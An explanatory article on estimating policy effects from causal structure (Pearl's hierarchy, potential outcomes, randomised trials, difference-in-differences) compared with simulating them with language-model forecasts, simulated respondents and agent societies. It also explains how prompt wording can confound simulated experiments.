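# Simulating the effects of a policy with language models versus deriving them from causal structure

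## What a counterfactual policy question asks

A counterfactual policy question asks what difference a rule, tax or programme makes, compared with what would happen, or would have happened, without it. Social scientists usually answer such questions from causal structure. They run an experiment, or they state which things influence which others and compute the effect from data. Since the early 2020s, people have also been able to ask a large language model, a program that writes text, for the answer, or have it play a few hundred imagined citizens and count the replies. Both methods can produce the same estimate, such as a ten-point rise in employment, but the basis for that estimate differs a good deal.

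A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it to follow instructions, using example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks with checkable results. Tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) describe how the model responds to a user's prompt. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a sampler draws one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process does not require a causal calculation, though the model may write one out or run one in code.

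### One question, three readings

Suppose a city offers its jobseekers a voluntary training course, and a councillor asks what the course does for employment. She could be asking any of three questions. The first is how employment rates differ between people who took the course and people who did not. The second is how many jobseekers would be in work if the city trained all of them, compared with none. The third concerns particular people, such as the graduates pictured in the programme's brochure, and how many of them would have found jobs without the course.

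Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call these readings associational, interventional and counterfactual, or seeing, doing and imagining. The ordering comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who illustrates it with a shop in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Sales records show what customers bought at the prices they faced, but the records alone cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled a price, because customers would react to the change.

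Interventional and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse, and everyday talk uses "counterfactual" for both. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads, and loses. As policies, calling heads and calling tails have the same expected winnings, so the interventional effect is zero. But this person would have won $10,000 by calling tails on this flip. Associations also differ from counterfactuals. Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, in *CoBe*, introduce a test of language models with an old example from philosophy: if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would have lived (supposing Oswald acted alone).

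Now put numbers on the city. It has 1,000 jobseekers, half of them highly motivated.

| | Jobseekers | Enrol in training | Find work if trained | Find work if untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated | 500 | 400 (80%) | 80% | 70% |
| Others | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50% | 40% |

The association comes directly from the city's files. Of the 500 people who enrol, 320 motivated people and 50 others find work, for a total of 370, or 74%. Of the 500 who don't enrol, 70 motivated people and 160 others find work, for a total of 230, or 46%. This gap of 28 percentage points is all a lender needs to guess which applicants will have a job next year.

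The 28-point gap in employment between people who enrol and people who don't is a poor guide to what the course does. If the city trains everyone, 400 motivated people and 250 others find work, or 65%. If it trains no one, 350 and 200 do, or 55%. The course therefore adds 10 points. The other 18 points arise because motivated people are more likely to enrol. They make up 80% of the enrolled and 20% of the rest, a difference of 60 points, and their employment rate is 30 points higher than other people's with or without training (60% of 30 is 18).

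### Potential outcomes and confounders

Statisticians make this precise by giving every person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with training and Y(0) the outcome the same person would have without it. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes it, since each jobseeker either trains or does not, and one of the two outcomes stays missing for good. What researchers can hope to learn is an average. The average treatment effect is

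ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E denotes the average over the whole population. In the city it is 10 points. The average over only those who enrolled, the effect on the treated, happens to be 10 points as well, because training helps both groups equally. That is a convenience of the example. If training lifted the motivated by 10 points and did nothing for the others, the average over everyone would be 5 points and the average over the enrolled 8.

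Motivation is a confounder here because it influences both who receives the intervention and the outcome, so the raw comparison is misleading. Besides exaggerating a benefit, confounding can make a harmful policy look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that physicians give mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did.

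The notation also relies on two unstated conditions, which Wang and colleagues spell out. "Training" must mean one specific treatment, and one person's outcome must not depend on whether others receive it. In their example, vaccination violates the second condition because one person's jab also protects the neighbours. Job training could violate it by hurting others. If vacancies are limited, a graduate may take a job that an untrained jobseeker would have filled, and the gain from training everyone would be less than 10 points.

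### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A causal model states which variables influence which, and how. In its fullest form, the structural causal model, it has four parts: background factors from outside the model, the variables inside it, a function that fixes each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the city, with M for motivation, T for training and Y for employment, three functions are enough:

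M ← f(U₁)
T ← g(M, U₂)
Y ← h(M, T, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything else that affects these variables, such as luck, health, or a relative with a job to offer. The model's diagram has arrows from M to T, M to Y, and T to Y.

To impose a policy, delete the function for the variable in question and write in a constant. Pearl's do-operator is the notation for this. Under do(T = 1), the line for T becomes T ← 1, and the other two lines stay as they were. Motivation no longer has any say in who trains. The difference between seeing and doing is then a difference between two probabilities:

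P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 74%, but P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 65%.

The 65% depends on the other lines staying as they were, an assumption economists call autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in real systems, because administering a treatment can change how people behave. For example, people required to take a course may put in less effort than those who volunteered for it. In that case h changes, and the 65% is wrong even though every number in the files is right.

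### Identification

An effect is identified when every causal model that fits the available data and the stated assumptions implies the same value for it.

If the city records motivation, and if motivation is the only confounder, the effect of training is identified. Compare trained with untrained people inside each group, then average the two differences using each group's share of the whole population:

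0.5 × (80 − 70) + 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 10.

The raw comparison goes wrong because it gives motivated people a weight of 80% in the average for the trained but 20% in the average for the untrained. The method also needs both trained and untrained people in each group. If every motivated jobseeker had enrolled, there would be no untrained motivated jobseekers to compare them with.

Suppose instead that the city never recorded motivation and we assume nothing about who enrols. Of those who enrolled, 370 found work. With training, anywhere from none to all of the 500 who stayed out might have found work, so training everyone would put between 370 and 870 people in work. By the same reasoning, training no one would leave between 230 and 730 in work. The effect of training could therefore be anything from −36 to +64 percentage points. Adding more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

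### Who needed the training

The graduates in the brochure call for a different quantity. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who trained and found work would have gone without work had they not trained:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | T = 1, Y = 1).

Its companion, the probability of sufficiency, concerns people who neither trained nor found work, and is the chance that training would have got them a job:

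PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | T = 0, Y = 0).

Lawyers often use the idea behind PN. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg describes the "but for" test with the example of a pedestrian who would not have been hurt but for the defendant speeding through a red light.

Suppose the city assigns training by lottery, which removes confounding, and finds that 65% of the trained and 55% of the untrained are in work. This result doesn't determine how many of the trained people in work would have been out of work without the course. For example, the following two populations of 1,000 people would produce the same result.

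| Type of jobseeker | Training never hurts | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Works with or without training | 550 | 200 |
| Works only with training | 100 | 450 |
| Works only without training | 0 | 350 |
| Works in neither case | 350 | 0 |

In both columns, 650 people work if everyone trains and 550 work if no one does. In the column where training never hurts anyone, 100 of the 650 people who work after training (15%) would not have worked without it. In the column where training hurts as many people as these totals allow, the figure is 450 (69%). The probability of sufficiency also differs. Of the 450 people who would be out of work without training, 100 (22%) would work if trained in the first case, and all 450 would in the second.

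Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Assuming that training never hurts anyone, which they call monotonicity, reduces each range to a single value, 15% for necessity and 22% for sufficiency. This assumption fails if even one jobseeker misses a good vacancy because they were in class that week.

Better records lower the upper limit on necessity a little, from 69% to about 62%. Among motivated people, only 30% would be out of work without training, so at most 30% can be people who would work only if trained. Among the others, the limit is 50%. The average of the two is 40%, and 40 out of 65 is about 62%.

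Combining the trial with the original enrolment files gives an answer for a different group, the people who chose to take the course. The trial implies that 450 of the 1,000 would be out of work without training. The files show 270 such people among those who did not enrol, so the other 180 must be among the 500 who did. Of those 500, 130 failed to find work even with training. At most 130 of the 180 can be among them, so between 50 and 180 of the 370 who enrolled and found work needed the course, or 14% to 49%. Neither the trial nor the files alone could give that range, and Tian and Pearl derive this benefit of combining the two kinds of data in general.

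### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gaps in the city's evidence are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that the three layers stay distinct for almost any structural causal model. Some interventional questions would remain open even if every association among the variables were known, and some counterfactual questions would remain open even after every possible experiment. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as a model in which the outcome copies the treatment with no noise. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use topology to prove a related result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a topologically negligible one.

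The theorem rules out reaching a causal conclusion without any causal knowledge, but Bareinboim and colleagues note that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. In the city example, the files alone allowed anything from −36 to +64 points, while the files plus one assumption about motivation gave 10 points. Even where data do not fix the answer to a higher-level question, they may confine it to a useful range. The theorem alone does not settle whether it limits language models, whose training text is full of experimental results and causal claims.

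### How research designs identify effects

Randomised trials are trusted because they replace the function g with a coin toss. Apart from chance differences, the two arms then have the same proportion of motivated people and match on every other trait, including those nobody recorded. The simple difference in average outcomes between the arms therefore estimates the average treatment effect for the people who entered the trial.

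Confounding can also make a helpful programme look harmful, the reverse of what happened in the imaginary city. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) revisits a real example, the National Supported Work demonstration, which in the 1970s offered up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects and assigned places at random. In the trial, training raised 1978 earnings by an estimated $886 for men and $851 for women. In 1986 Robert LaLonde kept the trained participants but replaced the randomised controls with people from national surveys, then applied the statistical adjustments of the day. The estimates varied widely between methods, and many were large and negative. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 on average in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with about $3,000 for men in the trial.

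Imbens and Xu find that modern methods improve on earlier ones in that their estimates roughly agree once analysts discard survey respondents who resemble nobody in the programme. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. In a placebo test, the analyst estimates the effect of training on earnings from before the training began, where the true effect must be zero. These tests generally fail on LaLonde's data, a sign that some confounder remains and that all the methods may share the same error.

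Where no one can randomise, difference-in-differences compares changes. Suppose the city opens the course only in its northern district. Employment among jobseekers there goes from 40% to 55%, while in the south it goes from 50% to 60%. The estimated effect on the north is

(55 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 5 points.

The parallel trends assumption is that, without the course, average employment in both districts would have changed by the same amount. The north may still differ from the south in unrecorded ways, so long as those differences would have stayed constant. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds a second assumption, often left unstated, that the course has no effect before it starts. This would fail if northerners stopped looking for work while they waited for a place. Analysts can weaken parallel trends by requiring it only among people with the same recorded characteristics,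 a version that *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) states formally.

Parallel trends is a popular but delicate assumption. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that it depends on the scale. Southern employment rose by 10 points, which is also a rise of a fifth. If northern employment would also have risen by a fifth, it would have reached 48%, and the effect is 7 points instead of 5. The assumption also depends on who enrols. People often sign up for training just after an unusually bad year, when their earnings would have recovered somewhat anyway, and the method counts that recovery as part of the course's effect. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which combinations of enrolment behaviour and earnings patterns keep the trends parallel, and use the same 1970s programme as one of their test cases.

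Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off to estimate an effect. Suppose the city admits only jobseekers who score below 50 on a skills test. People who score 49 and 51 are much alike, but only those who score 49 get the training. If employment jumps at 50, the size of the jump is the effect of training. This holds only if everything else that affects employment changes smoothly through the cut-off. People must not be able to push their own scores across it, and no other benefit can start or stop there. The design identifies the effect for people who score near 50, but not for those who score 20.

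### What makes an answer defensible

Suppose the city ran its lottery with 1,000 jobseekers in each arm and got the figures above. An analyst could then tell the councillor that training every current jobseeker instead of none would raise the share in work by about 10 points, from 55% to 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 points. This estimate assumes that graduates do not take jobs from other jobseekers, and that a course for everyone would work as well as the course in the trial.

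That reply specifies the quantity, which matters because 28 points, 10 points and "at least 15% of the successes" are all correct for the same city and course. It also specifies the population, which can change the estimate. In the 1970s programme, the estimated gain for men rose from $886 to $1,794 when later researchers limited the sample to men whose 1974 earnings were on file, a group with more long-term unemployment. Finally, the reply cites a source that others can check. An answer is grounded if its size can be traced to an experiment, to data with stated assumptions or to an explicit causal model. An ungrounded answer may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the answer alone.

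The reply should state its assumptions because they are what a critic should challenge. A labour economist who knows the city has few vacancies can immediately say that 10 points is too high, and roughly why.

Uncertainty comes from chance variation in the trial and from the assumptions behind the analysis. The interval of 6 to 14 covers only the chance variation for a trial of that size. It does not widen if an assumption is shaky, so the analyst has to vary the assumption and report how much the answer changes, as the 15% to 69% range does for necessity. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerstenberg imagines prosecutors showing a jury a computer simulation in which the defendant keeps to the speed limit and the crash does not happen. The jurors may well believe it, although either side could have built a hundred other simulations with different endings. He proposes having an expert run many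 simulations and testify to how often speed made the difference.

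## Three ways to get an estimated effect from a language model

Suppose a discussion forum is considering a bot that posts a calm reply to the first uncivil message in a thread. The forum's staff want to know how much the bot would reduce severe harassment. They could ask a language model to estimate the reduction (a direct forecast), have the model answer as individual forum users, one at a time (simulated respondents), or have it play many users who read and answer one another (a simulated society). All three methods depend on causal assumptions that are easy to miss.

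### Direct forecasts

A direct forecast starts from a description of the policy and of a study that would test it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gives models the plans that economists file before running an experiment, along with a question about one result. The question specifies the intervention, comparison group, outcome and unit, and usually the sample and period. One question is about the effect of several pooled treatment groups on the probability that a visitor buys something from a shop, in percentage points. The model, which has no web search or other tools, returns a mean and several percentiles. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles should contain the published result 80% of the time.

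For the forum, the answer might be a fall of 5 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 10. Forecasts of this kind have a good record on recent experiments, and Vivalt found that repeating a request gave nearly the same numbers. But if the description doesn't say whether the bot identifies itself as a bot or whether users can mute it, the estimate depends on assumptions about these points that the staff can't see.

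A direct forecast also predicts what a study would report, which may differ from the true effect. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt collected, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two used difference-in-differences to study school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. If trends were not parallel in those two studies, a perfect forecast of their results would reproduce their errors. The forecast's range also includes the study's chance variation, so it should be wider for a small trial of the bot than for a large one.

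### Simulated respondents

Researchers began using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents in the early 2020s. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) recounts how Lisa Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3, an early language model, detailed backstories, compared its answers with human surveys, and called the simulated groups silicon samples. John Horton proposed a counterpart for economics, Homo Silicus. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) describes how the researcher gives a simulated person an endowment, preferences and information, then puts that person into an experiment.

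Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, set out a current version of the procedure. (An A/B test is a randomised trial that a website runs on its visitors.) Each simulated respondent gets a persona, a context and a task. In their example, the persona is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The context is a banner offering either free shipping or a 20% discount for members, and the task is to say whether this person would click. The analyst repeats this for many personas and subtracts:

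estimated effect = average outcome with the new banner − average outcome with the old one.

For the forum, the context would be a thread with or without the bot's reply, and the task would be to predict whether the user would respond with an insult. If 12% of personas would respond with an insult without the bot's reply and 7% with it, the estimated effect is a fall of 5 percentage points. The same persona can also answer under both conditions, which gives the analyst both potential outcomes for every simulated user, whereas only one can be observed for a real user.

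One hidden assumption, which Hut and Masoero call persona completeness, is that, given the persona and the condition, nothing else about the person affects the response. They expect it to fail in practice because profiles don't record people's moods and intentions, which also affect responses. Another is that the simulated person stays the same when the condition changes. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of the treatment can lead the model to simulate a different kind of person.

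Hut and Masoero tried the procedure on 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer, with 1,000 simulated customers per test, each based on a real participant. The simulated effects were far too large, and the average error was several times the size of a typical real effect. The simulated effects had the right sign in 70% of the tests, but always guessing a positive effect would have been right in 57%. The real tests were so noisy that repeating one would give the same sign only 69% of the time.

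A model can also be asked for the difference between conditions directly. In an example from *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026), the model takes on a persona and estimates how much health insurance would change that person's number of doctor visits. This is a hybrid of a direct forecast and a simulated respondent. The reason to ask for the difference is that a model's accuracy in each condition doesn't determine its accuracy on the effect. If a model overstates both averages by 10 points, the errors cancel, but if it is 1 point too high in one condition and 1 point too low in the other, the estimated effect is off by 2 points, twice the size of a true effect of 1 point.

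### Simulated societies

In a simulated society, agents reply to one another, so the researcher can see how a forum thread ends. A respondent who reads a single message cannot show this, because one insult tends to draw another. Each agent has a profile and usually some memory of what it has seen and done. At every step, the program shows the agent part of the forum, the model chooses an action such as replying or leaving, and the program updates the forum for everyone else. After a set number of steps, the researcher counts the threads that escalated, then repeats the run from the same starting point with the bot switched on.

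Because results can change with the choice of model or the background wording, one pair of runs is not enough. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) handles this by adding a sentence with the rule to every agent's profile, leaving it out in the baseline, and taking the difference within each configuration. Apart from a sign convention, the estimate is

effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(rule) − Yᵢ(no rule)],

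where Yᵢ is the outcome in configuration i and N is the number of configurations. The spread of the N differences shows how much the effect depends on choices that ought not to matter.

Causal assumptions enter through the design of the simulated society as well as through the agents. Someone has to decide which posts an agent sees, in what order, and how much it remembers. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that agents trading in a small artificial market with the same supply and demand gave different answers to basic economic questions depending only on the rules of exchange.

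### From 25 agents to 12 million households

In the best-known early example, Joon Sung Park and co-authors populated a simulated town in 2023 with 25 "generative agents", characters that could remember, plan and reflect. Simulations then grew quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents and has been used to study subjects including universal basic income and hurricanes. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, mentions a simulation of labour-force participation among 8.4 million agents in New York City.

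In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed 500 million synthetic households from survey data and simulated borrowing decisions for 12 million of them under two conditions. Each household was considering a purchase of 20,000 yuan and could borrow up to that amount in the first condition, and both figures rose to 30,000 yuan in the second. A small model, trained on 2.9 million survey-based examples, chose whether each household would put off the purchase, borrow for half of it or borrow for all of it. A separate program then calculated each household's spending, cash and debt for the next twelve months. The 24 million choices and the accounts took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Raising the purchase amount and credit limit together increased average yearly consumption by 2,887 yuan and the share of households in default by 1.7 percentage points.

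Simulating 12 million households makes chance variation in the average tiny, but it doesn't reduce other errors. In a smaller exploratory run based on 207 records, Li, Wang and colleagues gave the same model the same financial details in English and in Chinese. The higher goal and limit raised consumption by 17,148 yuan with the English inputs and by 1,194 yuan with the Chinese ones. In the large run, all 2.4 million households with a decision-maker aged 65 or over put off the purchase in both conditions, which in effect builds in the assumption that a fifth of the population would never respond to easier credit.

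The households in this run also don't affect one another. One household's loan doesn't raise prices for the next, so the run is more like a set of simulated respondents than a forum. Even where agents interact, a large population may add less than it seems to. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces eight simulations, including AgentSociety and Park's town, by replacing each agent with a formula that takes little compute and is fitted to a small number of model responses. More agents show more precisely how the model responds, but they don't add information about people.

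### Effects inside the simulator

On a real platform, the communities that adopt strict rules are often the ones with the most trouble, so a raw comparison could make a useful bot look harmful. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulation removes this problem by construction. The researcher applies the do-operator by editing the program to set which threads get the bot, and nothing the agents do can influence that assignment.

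The difference between the two sets of runs is a causal effect on the simulated agents, provided the switch changes nothing except the bot. A randomised trial also measures an effect only on its own participants, but those participants are people. Goyal and colleagues call estimates from simulations "simulator-conditional" and want every claim based on them to include the words "in simulation".

They illustrate the idea with invented figures for a bot like the forum's. Imagine 1,000 simulated threads, run once without the bot and once with it. Without the bot 30% escalate to severe harassment, and with it 8% do, a fall of 22 points. Goyal and colleagues then treat the absence of the bot as the cause and calculate its probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, the quantities defined earlier for the training course:

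PN = 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73
PS = 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24.

These formulas assume monotonicity, which here means the bot never provokes an escalation that would not have happened without it. Counting threads shows where the figures come from and what happens if the assumption fails.

| Type of thread | Bot never provokes | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates with or without the bot | 80 | 0 |
| Escalates only without the bot | 220 | 300 |
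| Escalates only with the bot | 0 | 80 |
| Stays civil either way | 700 | 620 |

If the bot never provokes anyone, 220 of the 300 threads that escalate without it (73%) would have stayed civil with it. Those same 220 make up 24% of the 920 threads that stay civil with the bot. At the opposite extreme, the two figures are 100% and 33%. Goyal and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, for instance when users find the bot patronising. Researchers can use a simulator to look for this by running the same thread many times with and without the bot and checking whether some threads escalate more often with it.

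A moderator who asks whether a calm reply would have saved a particular thread needs the 73%, while a designer who wants to know how much of the forum's civility is due to the bot needs the 24%. The 22-point fall is probably the most useful figure for deciding whether to install the bot. All three figures depend on where the researchers set the threshold for severe harassment.

### What would have to match

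Goyal and colleagues consider a simulator adequate if its two escalation rates are close to the real rates with and without the intervention. A mismatch can affect some figures more than others. Suppose the agents escalate twice as often as people, so that the real rates are 15% and 4%. Necessity is still 73%, because it depends only on the ratio between the rates. The effect drops from 22 percentage points to 11, and sufficiency from 24% to 11%.

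Such an error is plausible. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a technology forum with 30 periods of real data from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulations had about the right numbers of users and new threads, but more comments, longer threads and higher average toxicity than the Voat data.

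To check the match, the forum would have to measure both real escalation rates by running an experiment with the bot, which the simulation was meant to avoid or postpone. Goyal and colleagues suggest testing simulators on interventions that researchers have already studied on real platforms, such as bans and explanations for removed posts. A simulator that gets the effect sizes wrong may still rank the interventions correctly, which would help a forum choose what to try first. Applying the test results to a new bot also requires assuming that the simulator predicts the bot's effect about as well as it predicted the effects of the tested interventions.

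### Comparisons with real experiments

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, recreated an experiment in which Facebook showed 61 million users messages about voting. Their simulation had about 20,000 agents, with profiles from US census data and connections from Twitter. As on Facebook, a message naming other users who planned to vote worked better than a plain reminder. But the social message directly raised turnout by 3.9 percentage points in the simulation, compared with 0.39 points in real voting records.

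The simulation also reversed the balance between direct and indirect effects. On Facebook, the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through social contacts, or 4.7 indirect votes for each direct one. The simulation produced 0.4 indirect votes for each direct one. A campaign that relied on it would overestimate the effect on people who saw the message and underestimate the effect on their friends.

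Shirani and Bayati offer several reasons why the simulated effect is larger than the one measured on Facebook. Their agents saw the message for up to 30 days, while Facebook showed it for one day. The agents also had no distractions and never met face to face. The choice of outcome may matter too. *Social networks and voter turnout* notes that on Facebook the social message raised self-reported voting by 2.08 points more than the plain reminder did, a much larger gap than in the official records. An agent's answer that it voted is arguably closer to a self-report than to an official record, but the simulated effect is still nearly twice the self-reported one.

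In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get people to engage with news. They showed 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and, in some conditions, replaced two or four of the posts with news. They then compared the results with those of a field experiment that had increased the share of news in YouTube recommendations.

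| | Rise in news shown (points) | Rise in news share of activity (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

The simulation and the YouTube study agree on the direction of the effect and roughly on its size per unit of extra news. This is encouraging but loose evidence, because the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows, while the YouTube study counted videos watched. The ratio in the simulation also falls as the amount of news rises. It is 1.11 at the amount closest to that in the YouTube study, which is the fairest comparison and the one where the two results agree least.

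The simulation's most striking result was that moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised news from 1% to 41% of all engagement, but there is no human study to check this against. Li, Wertz and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect. People scroll through a feed, but each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt, and language models can respond differently to text depending on where it appears in a long input. Even in the unmodified feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three positions. The simulation cannot separate the effect of prominence in the feed from the effect of coming early in the prompt.

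## How a prompt can confound a simulated experiment

Confounding can enter a simulated experiment through the wording of the prompt, even though simulated respondents can't choose their own treatment. A person in a real trial already has an age, a budget and a shopping history, which don't change when the researcher picks a price. For a simulated respondent, the model has to fill in any details the prompt leaves out. If the prompt includes a price, the model can use it to fill in those details, so they may differ from one price to another.

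Suppose a prompt lists a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $16.52, twice its usual price. In everyday shopping data, a price that high tends to come from an expensive shop, where Pepsi costs more as well. A model that has learned this pattern may simulate a customer in such a shop, who has little reason to switch to Pepsi. The prompt would then have changed the kind of shop and the price of Pepsi, although the researcher meant to change only the price of Coca-Cola.

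### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested whether this happens. They took a top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories, including ramen noodles, cat food and batteries, and recorded its usual price at Walmart in 2024. For each product, they wrote one prompt for each of 11 prices, from zero to double the usual price in steps of 20%. In each prompt, they told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery shop, gave the product and its price, and asked whether it would buy. They drew 50 responses per prompt, for a total of 22,000 simulated decisions.

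The prompts were blinded, meaning they gave no hint of an experiment or of the other prices. Researchers usually blind human subjects too, partly so that people don't adjust their answers to what they think the researcher wants.

For comparison, Gui and Toubia ran a preregistered survey of 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population. Each person saw all 40 products, each at one random price, and said whether they would buy it. The share who said they would buy fell as the price rose. In the simulation, the share rose at first and then fell, even when the analysis excluded the price of zero, which may be rare in the model's training data. A shop that trusted the simulation would conclude that it could sell more of a cheap product by charging more. The survey recorded intentions, so the comparison shows how well the model reproduces survey answers, which may differ from what people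 buy.

To find out what unstated details the model was supplying, Gui and Toubia gave it the current price and asked it to fill in what the customer paid last time, what a similar product from another brand costs, and how many days remain until the product expires. All three figures rose with the current price. In a real experiment, changing the current price could not change what a shopper paid last time. A longer list of blanks also produced sensible patterns, such as bigger grocery budgets for households with higher incomes. Inferring one detail from another helps the model simulate a believable customer, but it confounds the experiment when one of the details is the treatment.

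Invented numbers show how drift in a rival's price distorts the estimate. Suppose each extra dollar on the price of cola lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points if nothing else changes. Suppose also that, for each extra dollar, the model imagines the rival brand costing 60 cents more, and that each extra dollar on the rival raises the chance of buying the cola by 8 points. Simulated demand then falls by 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 points per dollar, about half the true effect. In symbols, if purchases are Y = βD + U, where D is the price and U is everything else that matters, the simulation returns

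slope = β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D).

Here that is −10 + 4.8. In an experiment with people, randomisation makes the second term zero, apart from chance.

The expiry date could distort the results more. If the model treats a low price as a sign that the yoghurt is about to go off, a price cut makes the product less attractive, and simulated sales can rise with the price. This might explain the left half of the odd demand curve, but Gui and Toubia don't measure how much each inferred detail contributes. The model filled in the blanks in separate prompts, so its answers show what it associates with a price, but it may not have used the same associations when simulating the purchase.

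### One prompt, two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. A prompt is ambiguous if the same wording serves two questions that have different correct answers. A prompt that merely states the price of the cola could be asking either of these:

q₁: Would the customer buy if the shop set the price at $16.52? The answer is P(Y | do(price)).
q₂: Would the customer buy where the price happens to be $16.52? The answer is P(Y | price).

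Let p be the prompt, a₁ and a₂ the correct answers to q₁ and q₂, and f(p) the model's reply (strictly, a probability distribution over replies). Because a₁ and a₂ differ, f(p) can match at most one of them, so any model, however capable, gets at least one of the two questions wrong.

The same would be true of a human expert who received the question in writing and could not ask what it meant. The theorem is almost true by definition, and its practical importance depends on empirical facts about which question the model tends to answer and how far apart the answers are. Gui and Toubia expect models to answer q₂ more often because the training text mostly describes prices that shops chose for their own reasons. The gap between the answers varies from case to case, and where nothing confounds price and purchases, they are the same and the ambiguity does no harm.

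A longer prompt can be more ambiguous than a short one. In one example from Gui and Toubia, a customer who has just read an article about sugar and health sees Coke with 39 grams of sugar per can, priced at $4.99 plus a soda tax. The researcher could be studying the price, the article or the sugar label, and each study would hold different things fixed.

For a policy question, the researcher has to decide what should stay fixed. If Coca-Cola alone raises its price, Pepsi's price should stay the same, at least at first. If a city taxes all sugary drinks, Pepsi's price should rise too, so a model that assumes a higher Pepsi price is partly right. A prompt that includes only the new price of Coke doesn't specify which of these has happened.

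*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a more general condition, which it takes from a 2025 analysis by Perkowski. Suppose a simulated person's answer equals the real person's answer plus an error that is the same under both conditions, an error b that depends on the condition, and random noise. On average,

simulated effect = true effect + (b₁ − b₀).

The simulated effect matches the human one only if b₁ = b₀, so that the error is constant and cancels. This condition fails when the imagined rival price changes with the treatment.

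A researcher who checks only averages can miss the problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) examines simulated versions of real people, built with GPT-4.1 mini, on a product-pricing task. The simulated people bought 43.1% of the time, 1.0 percentage point below the human rate, and 83.9% of their individual answers matched those of their human counterparts. But if simulated customers buy too little at low prices and too much at high ones, the errors can cancel in the average and still leave the slope of the demand curve wrong.

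### Respondents who change with the treatment

The same thing happens with newer models and in settings other than shops. Lin and colleagues attribute it to when a person's traits are set. In life, the traits come first, then the treatment, then the response. A language model reads a short persona and the treatment, and only then fills in the traits that the persona left open. They imagine a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health-coaching programs. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, but as someone who hardly exercises if the coach speaks in general terms. When he prefers one coach, the researcher can't tell whether that coach is better or the man has become easier to please.

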